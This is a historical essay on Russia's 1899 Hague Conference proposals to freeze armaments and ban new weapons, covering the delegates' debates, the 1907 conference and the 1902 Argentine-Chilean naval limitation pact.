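# The 1899 Hague proposal to freeze armaments and ban new weapon technologies

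## The Tsar's invitation and the rules of the conference

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the First Hague Peace Conference, which met in the Netherlands from 18 May to 29 July 1899 with delegates from 26 states. Governments of the time normally held such congresses to end a particular war, but this one met in peacetime to write rules. Russia wanted the states to stop enlarging their armies, navies and military budgets for some years, and to give up a list of weapons, several of which hardly existed yet. The conference rejected the freeze but adopted three declarations, short treaties that each forbid the use of a single weapon. One banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, but only for five years. The others banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas and bullets that expand in the body. A Second Conference, with 44 states, met from 15 June to 18 October 1907 and reconsidered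 the balloon ban.

An advance ban is an agreement to forbid a weapon before it exists or before armies have used it much. Scholars also call this ex ante or pre-emptive regulation. States have seldom tried advance bans, but Russia proposed several at once in 1899.

### The note of August 1898

When the foreign ambassadors in St Petersburg made their weekly call at the Russian Foreign Ministry on 24 August 1898, the foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, handed each of them a lithographed note. Holls (1900), who had sat in the American delegation, printed the note in full in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*.

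Muraviev wrote that governments had armed to keep the peace, but the more each of them armed, the less its arms served that purpose. He argued that armament diverted money and labour from ordinary production, and that much of the money went on the most advanced weapons, which would soon lose all value through "some fresh discovery in the same field". If this continued, he warned, it would lead to the catastrophe that governments were arming to avert. He proposed a conference on the problem but offered no plan for solving it.

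The complaint about short-lived weapons links military budgets to new weapons, because a state that keeps its army the same size for ten years can still ruin itself financially by re-equipping it every time a neighbour adopts a better gun.

Russia was asking for a freeze on armaments, not disarmament, although Muraviev did mention a "possible reduction" as an ideal, and many readers noticed only that. He told the British ambassador, Sir Charles Scott, that the appeal "did not invite a general disarmament", which few governments would have accepted, and that any effects could only be gradual. *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986) likewise describes a modest aim that left current armaments and the balance of power undisturbed. Newspapers still called the conference the "Disarmament Conference". Holls complained that most of them took the absence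 of any disarmament debate as proof of failure and sent their reporters home.

### The Russian programme

By the winter several powers had begun new rounds of arming. Muraviev admitted as much in a second circular, dated 11 January 1899 (30 December 1898 in the Russian calendar), and remarked to Scott that Britain was one of them. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, answered that Russia had done some arming of its own. The circular contained a list of eight subjects for the conference, the Russian programme. The first four concern armaments and weapons:

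1. States would agree, for a fixed period, not to increase their effectives (the troops they keep under arms in peacetime), their naval forces or the budgets for either. They would also begin to study how to reduce them later.
2. Armies and fleets would take up no new kind of firearm "whatever", no new explosive, and no powder stronger than those already in use, for rifles or for cannon.
3. States would restrict the use in land warfare of the "formidable explosives already existing", and would ban the throwing of projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by any similar means".
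4. States would ban submarine torpedo boats, "plungers" and similar craft in naval war, and would promise to build no more warships with rams, the reinforced bows with which a ship could hole an enemy.

Points 5 to 8 covered care for the wounded at sea, the protection of rescue boats, a code of land warfare that had gone unratified since 1874, and mediation and voluntary arbitration between states.

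Point 1 would have frozen the quantity of armaments and point 2 their quality. Neither included a definition or any means of inspection. English versions of point 2 also differ on what it would have prohibited. Holls gives the "use" of new firearms, while Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law*, gives their "introduction". Under Holls's wording, a state could stockpile a new rifle as long as no soldier fired it in war, whereas under Hull's it could not issue the rifle at all.

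Muraviev did not commit Russia to the eight points. He told Scott that they only indicated the kind of subjects to be discussed, and that his government might be unable to support some of them. Salisbury declined to give an opinion on them yet. Muraviev also ruled out any discussion of political relations between states or of existing treaties, so the conference could not address the disputes behind the arms buildup. French newspapers were already citing one of these disputes, Germany's possession of Alsace-Lorraine, as the reason France could not stop arming.

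### Why Russia asked

The best-documented motive for the Tsar's invitation is financial. European armies were adopting new quick-firing field guns, which fired far more shots a minute than older guns, and Russia had not yet paid for its own.

*New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), in New Zealand's *Wairarapa Age*, summarises a detailed account of what followed, published that year by the St Petersburg correspondent of the London *Daily Telegraph*. By Easter 1898 Germany and France had finished re-equipping, while Russia and Austria had not. General Alexei Kuropatkin, the Russian war minister, wrote in a memorandum that the new guns would cost both empires a great deal and leave them facing each other as before. He suggested a private agreement with Austria that neither would buy them. Muraviev took the memorandum to Sergei Witte, the finance minister, who disliked the idea. Witte said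 Austria was sure to refuse and would conclude that Russia's finances were in a bad way. He suggested that Russia instead invite all the powers to economise together. Muraviev reported this to the Tsar, and a council of ministers then rejected Kuropatkin's scheme and had before it a draft circular to the powers.

The correspondent was a friend of Witte's, and the story makes Witte look like the cleverest of those involved, so its division of credit deserves some suspicion. The core of the story has better support. Hull also traced the note to discussions among Kuropatkin, Witte and Muraviev about avoiding the cost of new artillery, though he put them in the summer and may have known the newspaper version. A century later Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, gave the same motive but added that Austria was already fitting out its army and Russia hoped not to have to match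 it. In either case, Russia faced spending heavily on guns that would give it no advantage.

The rival explanation is that the Tsar was inspired by a six-volume study of future war by Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway magnate. Bloch argued that modern weapons would make a war between great powers long, ruinous and impossible to win, and that it would end in the "bankruptcy of nations" and social collapse. Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, treats the book as the inspiration for the Tsar's invitation. Best is more cautious, noting that this explanation came from W. T. Stead, a British journalist and peace campaigner who had interviewed the Tsar, and that no diplomat or soldier believed it was the whole story. But he reports a specialist's assurance that Nicholas had seen a copy, which Witte had probably shown him.

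Nicholas's own motives are the hardest part to establish. Hull saw no sufficient reason to doubt his sincerity. The historian Carlton Hayes, in a passage that Econlib reprints, thought that neither the Tsar nor Muraviev quite deserved his reputation for idealism. Baker (2009), in *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)*, allows for both views: Russia may have been trying to escape an arms race it could not afford, but the Tsar took a genuine interest in Bloch and had his grandfather's example of banning a weapon by treaty. The Russian historian Istyagin, working from newly opened archives, instead emphasizes an unprecedented alliance between Russian diplomacy and the international peace movement. Best's guess is that the motives were mixed.

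The programme supports the financial explanation, at least for its second point. The general ban on new firearms extends Kuropatkin's bargain, which covered one gun and two empires, to all guns and all states. The cost of artillery also explains why the note came in 1898, but not why the programme included arbitration or the proposals on balloons and rams. Bloch's influence and the Tsar's own wishes may better explain those.

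### Reception

Witte had feared that Austria would read a Russian proposal as a confession of poverty. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read the note that way. Hucker quotes him dismissing it as an attempt to ease the "heavy drain on the resources" of Russia, and promising to go along with the "conference comedy" while keeping his dagger at his side. Herbert Peirce, the American chargé d'affaires in St Petersburg, found that his fellow diplomats thought the idea visionary. He reported that the Russian newspapers kept silent because the government had forbidden them to discuss it.

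Every government Russia had approached nevertheless accepted, Britain last, on 24 October 1898. According to Best, Germany did not want to reduce its armaments, but it also did not want to be isolated or portrayed as the villain in the foreign press.

In a long paper for the British delegates, the War Office warned that the talks might be a ruse to restrain the Royal Navy until a coalition could challenge it. It also argued that better weapons made wars shorter, citing 77 years of war and 23 of peace in the fourteenth century, compared with 21 of war and 78 of peace so far in the nineteenth. The figures do not prove this, since much besides weapons changed in five hundred years, but British and American delegates made much the same argument at The Hague whenever someone proposed limits on invention.

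The note excited many people outside government. More than a million people signed a women's petition supporting it. Stead started a penny weekly, *War Against War!*, and toured Europe to interview its rulers. His British campaign ended in a national convention in London in March 1899, but by then his plan for an international pilgrimage of peace had largely fallen through. The *Nomination for Nobel Peace Prize* record shows that Austrian members of parliament later nominated the Tsar for the 1901 prize. But Hucker finds that most activists quickly dropped disarmament and concentrated on arbitration, where they thought they could achieve something. That probably left the weapon bans with few organised supporters beyond the Russian delegation.

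### Procedure at The Hague

Twenty of the 26 states at the conference were European. The others were China, Japan, Persia, Siam, the United States and Mexico. Each state had one vote, but the great powers did most of the talking.

The conference divided its work among three commissions. The First Commission took points 1 to 4 and split into a military and a naval subcommission. In Hull's account, a Russian delegate would explain his government's proposal to the subcommission, which then accepted, amended or rejected it. A member acting as reporter wrote up the result, the full commission debated his report, and a plenary session of the conference gave final approval. The subcommissions did the difficult work, and a proposal that failed there was rarely revived.

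This gave great influence to the technical delegates, the army and navy officers governments had sent to advise their diplomats. Britain's naval expert was Vice-Admiral Sir John Fisher, who told people at parties that talk of humanising war was nonsense. The United States sent Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval strategist, and Germany sent Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff. These men understood the weapons far better than the diplomats did, and their own services would have to give up any that were banned. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, disagreed with Mahan over one of the bans and asked in his diary what a layman could do against the foremost military and naval experts of the day.

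States could also cast a conditional vote, which counted in favour only if every other state also voted in favour. A government might do this if it was willing to give up a weapon along with all its rivals, but not alone.

Because votes cast on condition of unanimity lapse if any state refuses, a count can overstate support for a ban. Suppose ten states vote, with six in favour on condition of unanimity, two in favour outright, and two against. Eight states have voted for the ban, but the six conditional votes lapse, leaving only two states willing to bind themselves. A single vote against would have had the same effect. This happened in the vote on naval guns, where Hull records seven votes in favour and three against. All seven were conditional, so they all lapsed.

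A conditional vote also let a government that privately wanted to keep a weapon appear humane by voting to ban it, while counting on another state to refuse. The tallies do not show which states were doing this. If the condition failed, a state could withdraw its support but did not have to. When the United States refused the ban on gas shells, Britain withdrew its support, but the other 24 states signed.

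### From a vote to a binding rule

Votes at The Hague were not binding. The conference recorded its results in a Final Act, which Baker describes as a non-binding summary. It listed three conventions, the three declarations and six *voeux*, or wishes, which expressed opinions without committing any government. The delegates signed in alphabetical order by country on the morning of 29 July. Each convention and declaration was a separate treaty, so a government could join one without joining the others.

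A state that signed a treaty became a contracting power, with a legal duty to obey it, only when its authorities at home ratified it. Nearly all the signatories had ratified the three conventions by 1901, according to Baker. Each declaration needed its own ratification, and a government that disliked a ban could refuse to sign it, or sign it and never ratify it.

Even a ratified declaration was binding only in a war between contracting powers. Under its general participation clause, it stopped being binding as soon as a state outside the treaty joined either side. Suppose France and Germany had ratified a ban and Britain had not. If France and Germany fought, neither could use the weapon. If Britain then joined the French side, the ban would no longer bind France or Germany, and Germany could use the weapon against French as well as British troops.

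The clause protected a contracting power from having to observe a ban while fighting a coalition that included a state not bound by it. This was a serious drawback in a Europe of alliances, because one state that stayed out could undo a ban for everyone in a general war. States that Russia had not invited were outside the declarations from the start. Britain refused to accept the Transvaal or the Orange Free State attending as sovereign states. Within three months of the signing it was at war with both, and none of the declarations applied to that war.

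### The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868

The form of these treaties also came from a Russian initiative, thirty years earlier. In 1863 the Russian army had introduced a rifle bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, to blow up enemy ammunition wagons. Later versions also burst in flesh. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of the fight, so the explosion worsened his injuries without any military benefit. Tsar Alexander II, Nicholas's grandfather, invited other governments to renounce such bullets, and their delegates signed the St Petersburg Declaration in December 1868.

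The delegates banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit that covered rifle bullets but not artillery shells. Russia had first hoped to keep the bullets for use against wagons, but the other delegates preferred a complete ban because soldiers could hardly choose cartridges by target during a battle. The parties renounced the weapon "in case of war among themselves" (quoted in Finabel, 2026). Britain had insisted on reciprocal terms. These left parties free to fire explosive bullets at peoples outside the treaty, especially colonial enemies, which is hard to reconcile with a purely humanitarian purpose.

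Prussia tried to widen the talks to new weapons in general, and Britain objected. British diplomats reasoned that their country, with its small army, great wealth and inventive engineers, would lose more than its rivals from any limit on applying science to war. The conference adopted only a ban on the one bullet and a general principle in the preamble against needless suffering.

The drafters of 1899 followed this pattern closely. Each declaration named one weapon, banned its use but not its manufacture or possession, and bound only the contracting powers in wars with each other. The signatories of the gas declaration, which Hull prints, began by appealing to the sentiments of the 1868 St Petersburg declaration. Several armies had already made explosive bullets by 1868, so the delegates at St Petersburg could say fairly exactly what one did to a human body. Nobody at The Hague could say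 as much about a bomb from a steerable airship or a shell full of gas.

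## The proposal to freeze armies, navies and their budgets

The freeze was the first item in the Russian programme, but the First Commission postponed it. On 26 May the commission's president, the Belgian statesman Auguste Beernaert, persuaded the members to settle easier subjects first, hoping that agreement on those would help with the freeze. The debate opened on 23 June, halfway through the conference. Beernaert began with questions that Russia had not answered, which Holls prints. He asked whether states should limit their troops, their spending or both, how they should set the figures, and how anyone could verify them. He also asked whether the armies of 1899 should serve as the baseline and how the limits would deal with the defence of colonies.

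### The Russian proposals

Baron de Staal, the Russian ambassador who presided over the whole conference, spoke first for Russia and left the details to two officers. Colonel Gilinsky made three proposals about armies:

1. For five years, no power would increase the number of troops it kept in the home country in peacetime.
2. The powers would write that number into the agreement for each of them, if they could, leaving out colonial troops.
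3. For the same five years, they would hold their military budgets at the present level.

Captain Scheine asked the naval powers to fix their budgets for three years and not to raise the total during that time. They would also publish in advance the tonnage of warships they planned to build (though not the types), the number of officers and men, and the cost of coastal fortifications, docks and arsenals.

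The proposal would have frozen army budgets at their 1899 level, but let each government set its own naval budget and then held it to that figure. This difference caused trouble in the naval debate.

Gilinsky argued that armed peace had become worse than war in one respect, because a country might fight once in twenty or thirty years but paid every year in between for an army larger than those of past wars. He also denied that Russia had a selfish interest in the plan. Russia called up only 26 to 29.5 per cent of its young men, he said, while other states took at least twice that share, so Russia was offering not to enlarge its army even though it had more room to do so than its neighbours.

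Even a small share of a very large population makes a large army. Lacoste, in *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*, puts Russia's population in 1900 at 135.6 million and Germany's at 56 million. He argues that a war between lightly armed forces would have favoured Russia, which could mobilise more men than any other country, and that the industrial powers gained on Russia with every round of new weapons. Russia was also short of money for artillery.

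General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands had spoken for the plan before Gilinsky presented it. He compared the governments to Alpine climbers on one rope at the edge of an abyss, who would die unless they all stopped together. Russia wanted a treaty for the same reason. A state that stopped arming alone would fall behind, so even a government that hated the expense had a reason to keep arming.

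### Schwarzhoff's objection

At the next sitting, which Hull dates to 26 June and Holls to the 27th, Gilinsky explained the exception for colonies. Colonies were often in danger or at war, he said, so states had to be free to reinforce them. Russia had no overseas colonies, but some of its possessions were just as hard to reach, and he asked for the same freedom in Central Asia and the Amur district in the Far East.

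Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff replied for Germany. Before turning to Gilinsky's proposals, he rejected den Beer Poortugael's warning of an abyss. He said that the German people were not sinking under taxes but growing richer every year, and that they regarded military service as a patriotic duty.

His main argument was that the number of troops in barracks is a poor measure of an army's strength. Strength also depends on how long conscripts serve, how many trained reservists the state can recall and how often it drills them, how well educated the recruits are, where the army corps are stationed, and what railways and fortresses the country has. Each nation had combined these elements according to its own history, geography and resources. He did not think an international agreement could freeze one element and ignore the rest.

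Suppose two neighbours, A and B, each keep 500,000 men under arms. A's conscripts serve for two years and B's for five, so A sends home 250,000 trained men a year and B sends home 100,000. If both can recall a man for ten years after his discharge, and we ignore deaths, A has 2.5 million reservists and B has one million. In a war, A can field three million men against B's one and a half million, although their peacetime armies are the same size. If A also has better railways, it can get its men to the frontier sooner, and the gap will be even wider in the first weeks.

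If both accept Gilinsky's freeze and B then cuts its term of service to two years, B keeps its promise, because it still has 500,000 men in barracks. But it now trains and releases about 250,000 men a year, and by the end of the five-year agreement its reserve has grown from one million to about 1.75 million. Schwarzhoff argued in his second speech that a power could become much stronger in this way without changing its troop numbers, and that its neighbours, who might not be able to copy the method, would need to be free to respond in some other way.

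Railways could change the military balance just as much, and an agreement on troop numbers would not have accounted for them. Argentina's rail network grew from 8,600 kilometres in 1890 to 16,800 in 1900. Lacoste writes that by then troops could cover in two days distances that had taken two months during the Paraguayan war of the 1860s.

Schwarzhoff also objected to the exemptions. He said some territories lay outside the home country but so close to it that troops stationed there would certainly join a war in Europe. He named none, but French Algeria fits the description. He also asked why a country overseas should limit its own army if the only troops threatening it were colonial ones, which would remain free to grow. Japan was in roughly that position, since the Russian forces it had most reason to fear were on the Amur, where Gilinsky wanted no limit.

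### The answers to Schwarzhoff

Gilinsky used the point about railways to argue for a freeze. He said that a country with few lines needs a large standing army because help will take a long time to arrive, so a country with many lines can reduce its army, or at least stop enlarging it. This was a fair reply to Germany, which had the railways and so could have accepted a freeze, but it did not address the risk to a state with a poor network and a well-connected neighbour. Gilinsky conceded that there would have to be exceptions for overseas countries, especially for small armies and those still being formed, and he hoped for a formula that would satisfy most states if not all.

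The two Dutch delegates argued for a limit but said little about how to measure one. Jonkheer van Karnebeek doubted that national defence required all this military spending. He thought much of it came from competition, which an agreement could reduce. He also warned that enemies of the social order would benefit if governments gave up too readily because of technical difficulties. Den Beer Poortugael said he had been talking about the future, and the path states were on was dangerous even for the richest of them. Dr Stancioff of Bulgaria added that armed peace was ruinous for small countries, which needed the money for industry and farming.

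Schwarzhoff's objection shows that the freeze was imprecise, but not that it was impossible. He was right that a limit on troop numbers would not have frozen the balance of power, though nothing else was freezing it in 1899 either. Over five years, states could build railways and retrain their reserves with or without a cap. The cap would have removed one way of growing, and Gilinsky's budget limit would have restricted several others, since extra recruits need rifles, uniforms and instructors. Neither Hull nor Holls records any reply from Schwarzhoff to the budget limit itself.

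Imprecise limits were still a problem between rivals who distrusted each other. A state that saw its neighbour gaining in some respect the freeze did not cover would have had to accept it until the term ran out, and Russia had proposed no inspections to settle suspicions. The exemption for Central Asia and the Amur was a worse fault, because it would have let Russia raise unlimited new troops there and move some of them west. Negotiators could perhaps have fixed this with a separate ceiling for those districts. Gilinsky had invited amendments, but Schwarzhoff offered none.

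Schwarzhoff ended his speech with a different kind of objection. Gilinsky had pointed out that a five-year limit was nothing new, since Germany already fixed the size of its army for years at a time. Schwarzhoff answered that the current army law provided for continuous increases until 1902 or 1903, and that until then Germany could not keep the same number of men for even two years running. This was probably the real obstacle, because Germany had decided to enlarge its army and a better way of measuring armies would not have changed that decision.

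Baron de Bildt, the delegate of Sweden and Norway, objected that a freeze would hold every state to the forces it had on the day of signing, a difficulty Schwarzhoff had not addressed. Most of the Swedish army's permanent units still followed a two-century-old system that the country was replacing. He said Sweden sympathised with the Tsar's aim but could not promise to keep such an army for five years. He also complained that the Russians had not distinguished between armies fit for attack and those, like his own, that were plainly meant for defence.

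### The technical committee

Beernaert proposed sending the Russian plans to committees of experts. Seventeen states voted in favour, Germany and Austria-Hungary voted against, and Denmark, Greece and Switzerland abstained. The vote shows only that most governments did not want to refuse the Tsar an inquiry, so it does not establish that Germany was isolated.

The military committee met twice and kept no minutes. On 30 June it reported that every member except Gilinsky thought it would be very difficult to fix the number of troops, even for five years, without also regulating the other elements of national defence. They thought it would be just as difficult to regulate those elements by treaty, since every country organised them on different principles. This was Schwarzhoff's argument, and the French, British and Italian officers had now endorsed it. A majority thought the governments should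 study the question further. Beernaert invited discussion of the report, and when nobody responded, he treated the silence as approval.

Some of the experts did not want to be named in the report to the full conference. When the Romanian delegate proposed listing them, Captain William Crozier of the United States objected that they had acted as individual experts and had not represented their governments. The commission overruled him by twelve votes to ten, with one abstention. Sources disagree on whether Crozier himself was on the committee. The official reporter and Hull both list him as a member, but the minutes of the meeting that chose the committee do not, and neither does Holls, his fellow delegate.

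His distinction had some substance, because seven or eight officers had judged the plan by its military effects and the commission then accepted their opinion as an answer to a political question. General Zuccari of Italy said more directly that his country's laws fixed the size of its army and that his government did not intend to change them.

### The naval budgets

Scheine's plan did no better. In the naval subcommission only the Dutch representative approved of it, while delegates from eight countries raised objections.

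Several of these concerned parliaments. Ministers in many countries shared control of the budget with a legislature, and some legislatures changed every year or after a very short term. A minister who promised a figure for three years would be making a promise on behalf of members not yet elected. This was a real difficulty, but governments had ways around it. A parliament that ratified a treaty would have accepted the figure itself, and the German Reichstag already set the size of the army for five years at a time.

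The way Scheine had set the baseline gave the delegates a better objection. A government would have to choose its budget without knowing what its rivals would choose, and could not raise it afterwards. If two naval powers each expect to spend £10 million next year, but one declares £10 million and the other £12 million, the first is limited to the smaller budget for three years. A power that declares £12 million loses nothing if its rival declares less, because it may always spend below its limit. Each government therefore has a reason to declare £12 million. Navies usually find ships to spend their budgets on, so the agreement could end with both powers building more than they would have without it.

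The simplest way to remove the incentive to exaggerate is to base limits on past spending, which states cannot inflate afterwards. Gilinsky had in effect done this for armies. Hull mentions that statesmen later proposed holding each state's military budget for five years to what it had spent in the previous five. Such limits would, however, reward the states that had already spent the most and hold back those trying to catch up.

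Britain and Germany had opposite reasons to dislike a naval limit. By Lacoste's figures, Britain had about 1,065,000 tons of warships in 1900, against 383,000 for Russia and 285,000 for Germany, so a limit that preserved the navies' relative strengths would have suited it well. Scheine's plan would not have preserved them, because each government would have fixed its spending for three years before it knew what the others would spend. Britain could not have kept to its policy, in place since 1889, of having a navy as strong as the next two combined. The War Office also already suspected a trap.

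Germany was the state trying to catch up. Lacoste dates its decision to build a first-rank fleet to 1896. A strict freeze would have left it with little more than a quarter of Britain's tonnage, and even a loose one might have let other states object to its shipbuilding programme.

The naval delegates could not agree on how to refuse the proposal. A motion to send the problem back to the governments for study, so that a later conference could try to solve it, failed with five votes in favour, five against and five abstentions. Scheine then moved that the delegates ask their governments for instructions at once, so that the present conference could decide. Seven states voted for this, one voted against and seven abstained. Hull does not name the states on either side.

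By 30 June the commission had decided that too little time was left to obtain instructions. This looks like a polite excuse, since the conference sat for another month and delegates could reach their capitals by telegraph. Scheine resisted for a while and then gave way. The commission referred the naval budgets to the governments for study, a course the subcommission had rejected on a tied vote four days earlier.

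### Bourgeois's resolution

At the same sitting on 30 June, Bildt had refused to let the army proposals be dropped without comment. He told the commission that the conference had faced one of the great problems of the century and had done very little about it. Whatever it achieved on arbitration or the Red Cross, he said, the public would protest that it was not enough, and most of the delegates would know in their consciences that the public was right.

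Léon Bourgeois, a former French prime minister who led his country's delegation, spoke next. He accepted the experts' account of the difficulties but thought that Schwarzhoff had missed the general question. He said that France, like Germany, could afford its army, but that both would grow richer faster if they spent some of that money productively. He proposed a resolution that limiting the world's military burdens was "greatly to be desired" for the material and moral welfare of mankind. The commission adopted it by acclamation, then agreed that it also covered navies.

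The resolution contained no figure, date or procedure, and it obliged no one to act. Germany could support it without changing its army law. Bourgeois presented it as moral support for governments that wanted to go further, and as proof to the public that the delegates had examined the problem honestly.

The American delegates supported the resolution, but at the commission's last meeting they put on record that they were expressing no opinion on what the states of Europe should do, since the matter concerned Europe alone. They said American forces were so small relative to the country's territory and population that they could not add to anyone else's burden. A rival admiral, however, would have looked at the number of ships, not the ratio to population. In Lacoste's table the United States had 333,000 tons of warships in 1900, more than Germany, and this looked modest only relative to its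 population of 76 million.

The full conference approved the commission's reports unanimously and without discussion on 21 July. Holls, who thought the conference a great success in other ways, doubted that states would ever limit armaments by treaty. He wrote that a nation accepting a limit was in effect promising to be more or less unready for what might be the greatest crisis it ever faced. He expected no progress until countries had learned from years of experience that they could settle their disputes peacefully.

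### The question returns in 1907

The governments did not carry out the study they had recommended. When Russia drew up the programme for the Second Conference, it explicitly left out limits on forces. Hull reports three explanations: the resistance to the proposal in 1899, Russia's wish to replace its losses from the war with Japan, and the fear of a quarrel. Alexander Nelidow, the Russian who presided over the 1907 conference, publicly gave the fear of a quarrel as the reason.

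Britain now championed arms limitation. Its Liberal government had committed itself to the policy, and Hull thought that public demand for it was stronger there than anywhere else. Britain also had more to gain than in 1899. In 1906 the Royal Navy had launched *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every earlier one, and other navies were starting to copy it. *O altfel de cursa navala in America Latina* (Boza, 2026) describes how the mania for such ships gripped the great powers that year and soon spread to the Balkans and South America. A pause would have spared Britain the cost of an enormous new naval race while it still had the lead, as Germany could see.

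The United States joined Britain in reserving the right to raise the question, although eight years earlier it had called the matter Europe's business. France, Spain and Italy were willing to discuss it. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Japan and Russia said they would not take part in any discussion. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, said that nobody had offered a practical solution.

Sir Edward Fry, the first British delegate, spoke for ten minutes on 17 August, two months into the conference. Military spending by the United States, Japan and the countries of Europe, excluding Turkey and Montenegro, rose from more than £251 million in 1898 to more than £320 million in 1906, an increase of about 27 per cent in the eight years after the Tsar's appeal.

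Fry's one concrete offer was for Britain to exchange plans for new warships and their expected costs each year with any power willing to do the same. He hoped these exchanges would lead governments to agree on reductions. In 1899 Scheine had also wanted states to publish their planned tonnage, but he had attached this to a ceiling on spending. Fry proposed no ceiling and said that each government had the right to decide what its own defence required. His plan might have calmed an arms race driven by false rumours, but it could do little if each side already knew what the other was building and meant to outbuild it.

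He then moved a resolution to confirm that of 1899 and declare it "highly desirable" that governments study the question seriously, since military spending had increased in nearly every country. The American, French and Spanish delegates supported him. So did Nelidow, though he remarked that the question was no riper than in 1899 and that a fruitless debate would only do harm. The conference adopted the resolution by acclamation and took the matter no further.

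### The Argentine-Chilean pact of 1902

During the same sitting the delegates heard the text of a treaty in which Argentina and Chile had limited their navies, and they applauded it vigorously. The two states had signed it in Santiago on 28 May 1902. An English version, *Convention between Chile and the Argentine Republic* (1907), had appeared in the *American Journal of International Law* the month before Fry's speech.

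Chile and Argentina had quarrelled for years over their border in the Andes, and each had bought warships to frighten the other. Lacoste calculates that by 1900 Chile had about 33 kilograms of warship per inhabitant, Argentina about 22 and Britain 26. Early in 1902 Chile ordered two battleships of 11,800 tons each from British yards, and Argentina had two armoured ships of about 8,000 tons on order in Genoa. Historians disagree about which country ordered first. Couyoumdjian, in *Venta de los blindados Constitución y Libertad*, describes the Argentine order as a response to Chile's, while Lacoste places it before Chile's.

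The Chilean collection *La Paz Chileno-Arjentina* gives the full text of the convention. Its main terms were these:

- Both governments gave up the warships they had under construction and agreed to buy no others for the time being.
- Within a year of ratification they would reduce their fleets to a *discreta equivalencia*, meaning a reasonable or prudent equivalence, which they would work out in further talks.
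- For five years neither would enlarge its navy without giving the other eighteen months' notice.
- Coastal fortifications remained free of limits, and so did vessels intended only for the defence of ports, among them submarines.
- Neither would sell its surplus ships to a country that had a dispute with the other.

The third term allowed either side to rearm as long as it gave eighteen months' notice. But British yards had promised to deliver Chile's battleships in the same amount of time, so a government that received notice could order its own ship and expect it at about the same time as its rival's. Neither side could gain much by surprise, so each had less need to build in advance.

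The phrase *discreta equivalencia* was open to the same objection Schwarzhoff had made about troop numbers, because two fleets of equal tonnage may be far from equal in battle. The British minister in Santiago compared the two navies that June and judged Chile's ships weaker in number, type and quality, though he thought its better crews partly made up for this. The two governments did not try to define equivalence in the treaty. In notes exchanged on the day of signing, they agreed that the arbitrator, the British government, would decide the matter if they could not settle it themselves.

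Critics in both countries feared that their navies would have to give up ships they needed. On 10 July the negotiators signed a further statement that equivalence did not require any sale, and that each state could disarm ships instead. Each would keep the fleet it needed, Chile for the Pacific and Argentina for the Atlantic and the River Plate. In January 1903 they agreed that both states would sell their new ships, which the arbitrator would hold until the sale. Chile would disarm the battleship *Capitán Prat*, and Argentina would disarm the *Garibaldi* and the *Pueyrredón*. Neither state would rearm these ships without eighteen months' notice.

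The pacts also got through both countries' legislatures. The Chilean Senate approved them unanimously. A handful of deputies delayed the lower house for weeks, but it then passed the naval convention by 53 to 13. The Argentine chamber approved the pacts by 62 to 5.

Hull believed that Argentina and Chile had acted in response to the Hague resolution of 1899, and Lacoste likewise credits them with heeding the Tsar when Europe would not. Couyoumdjian's account, which draws on the papers of a London merchant house, gives more weight to money. Chile had borrowed in London at a little over 5 per cent in 1896, but by 1902 it could get only a small loan, at 7 per cent. Some German banks were ready to lend more if their adviser in Valparaíso approved, but he refused, arguing that the money would buy arms and make war more likely. In March an Argentine financier, Ernesto Tornquist, asked Barings and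 Rothschilds, the London bankers of both governments, to get the Foreign Office to intervene, and it did. British investors had a great deal of money in the region's railways and did not want a war there. The negotiators wrote in the convention that it came from the initiative and good offices of the British government, and they did not mention The Hague.

The political settlement mattered as much as the money. Britain was already arbitrating the border dispute. On the same day as the naval convention, Argentina and Chile signed a general arbitration treaty and a declaration that neither sought foreign territory. Chile had feared that Argentina would intervene in its unresolved dispute with Peru and Bolivia, and now had an assurance that it would not. At The Hague in 1899, by contrast, political disputes were off the agenda, so the European powers had to consider limiting their arms without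 addressing their reasons for arming. Any agreement also had to satisfy 26 governments, which had no common banker to refuse them credit and no arbitrator they all trusted.

The Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817, by which Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, predates the pact that Lacoste calls the first arms limitation agreement in history. The pact took four new ships out of a South American arms race, but they went to other navies. When a London firm tried to sell the Chilean pair abroad, Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty, asked it to stop because he feared they would go to someone who could cause Britain trouble. Britain bought them in December 1903. Japan bought the Argentine ships as it prepared for war with Russia.

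The treaty's five-year term was running out when the delegates at The Hague applauded it. Brazil had never been a party to it, and Boza writes that within a few years of 1906, Argentina, Brazil and Chile were all competing in dreadnoughts. *Naval arms race between Argentina, Chile and Brazil (1891-1923)* attributes this competition to a regional search for prestige, which lasted into the 1920s.

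## The proposal to ban new guns, powders and explosives

The second point of the Russian programme, the freeze on new weapons, went to both subcommissions. Captain Scheine presented it to the naval one and Colonel Gilinsky to the military one, and both men soon had to explain what counted as a new weapon.

### What counted as new

Scheine told the naval delegates that by "new kinds of firearms" he meant an entirely new type, not transformations or improvements of an old one. According to Hull, they immediately raised two difficulties. Admiral Pephau of France said that a new type of cannon was merely an old type that had gradually changed and improved. Captain Sakamoto of Japan asked whether "new" included a weapon already invented but not yet adopted by any state.

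Gunners measure the length of a barrel in calibres, one calibre being the width of the bore. To illustrate Pephau's point, suppose a navy orders guns of 35 calibres one year, 36 the next, and so on for ten years. No gun in the series is an entirely new type, so the navy never breaks Scheine's rule, but it ends up with a 45-calibre gun far more powerful than the first. Only a numerical limit that no gun may exceed would prevent this.

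Sakamoto's question mattered because some weapons were at exactly that stage in 1899, including the automatic rifle, which uses the force of each shot to load the next round. Banning such weapons would waste the money states had spent developing them, but exempting them would let any government claim that its next gun already existed on paper. The American delegates, in a report reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *American Foreign Policy* (1920), described the subject as arms "which had been or might be hereafter invented", so they, at least, thought that both existing and future inventions were under discussion.

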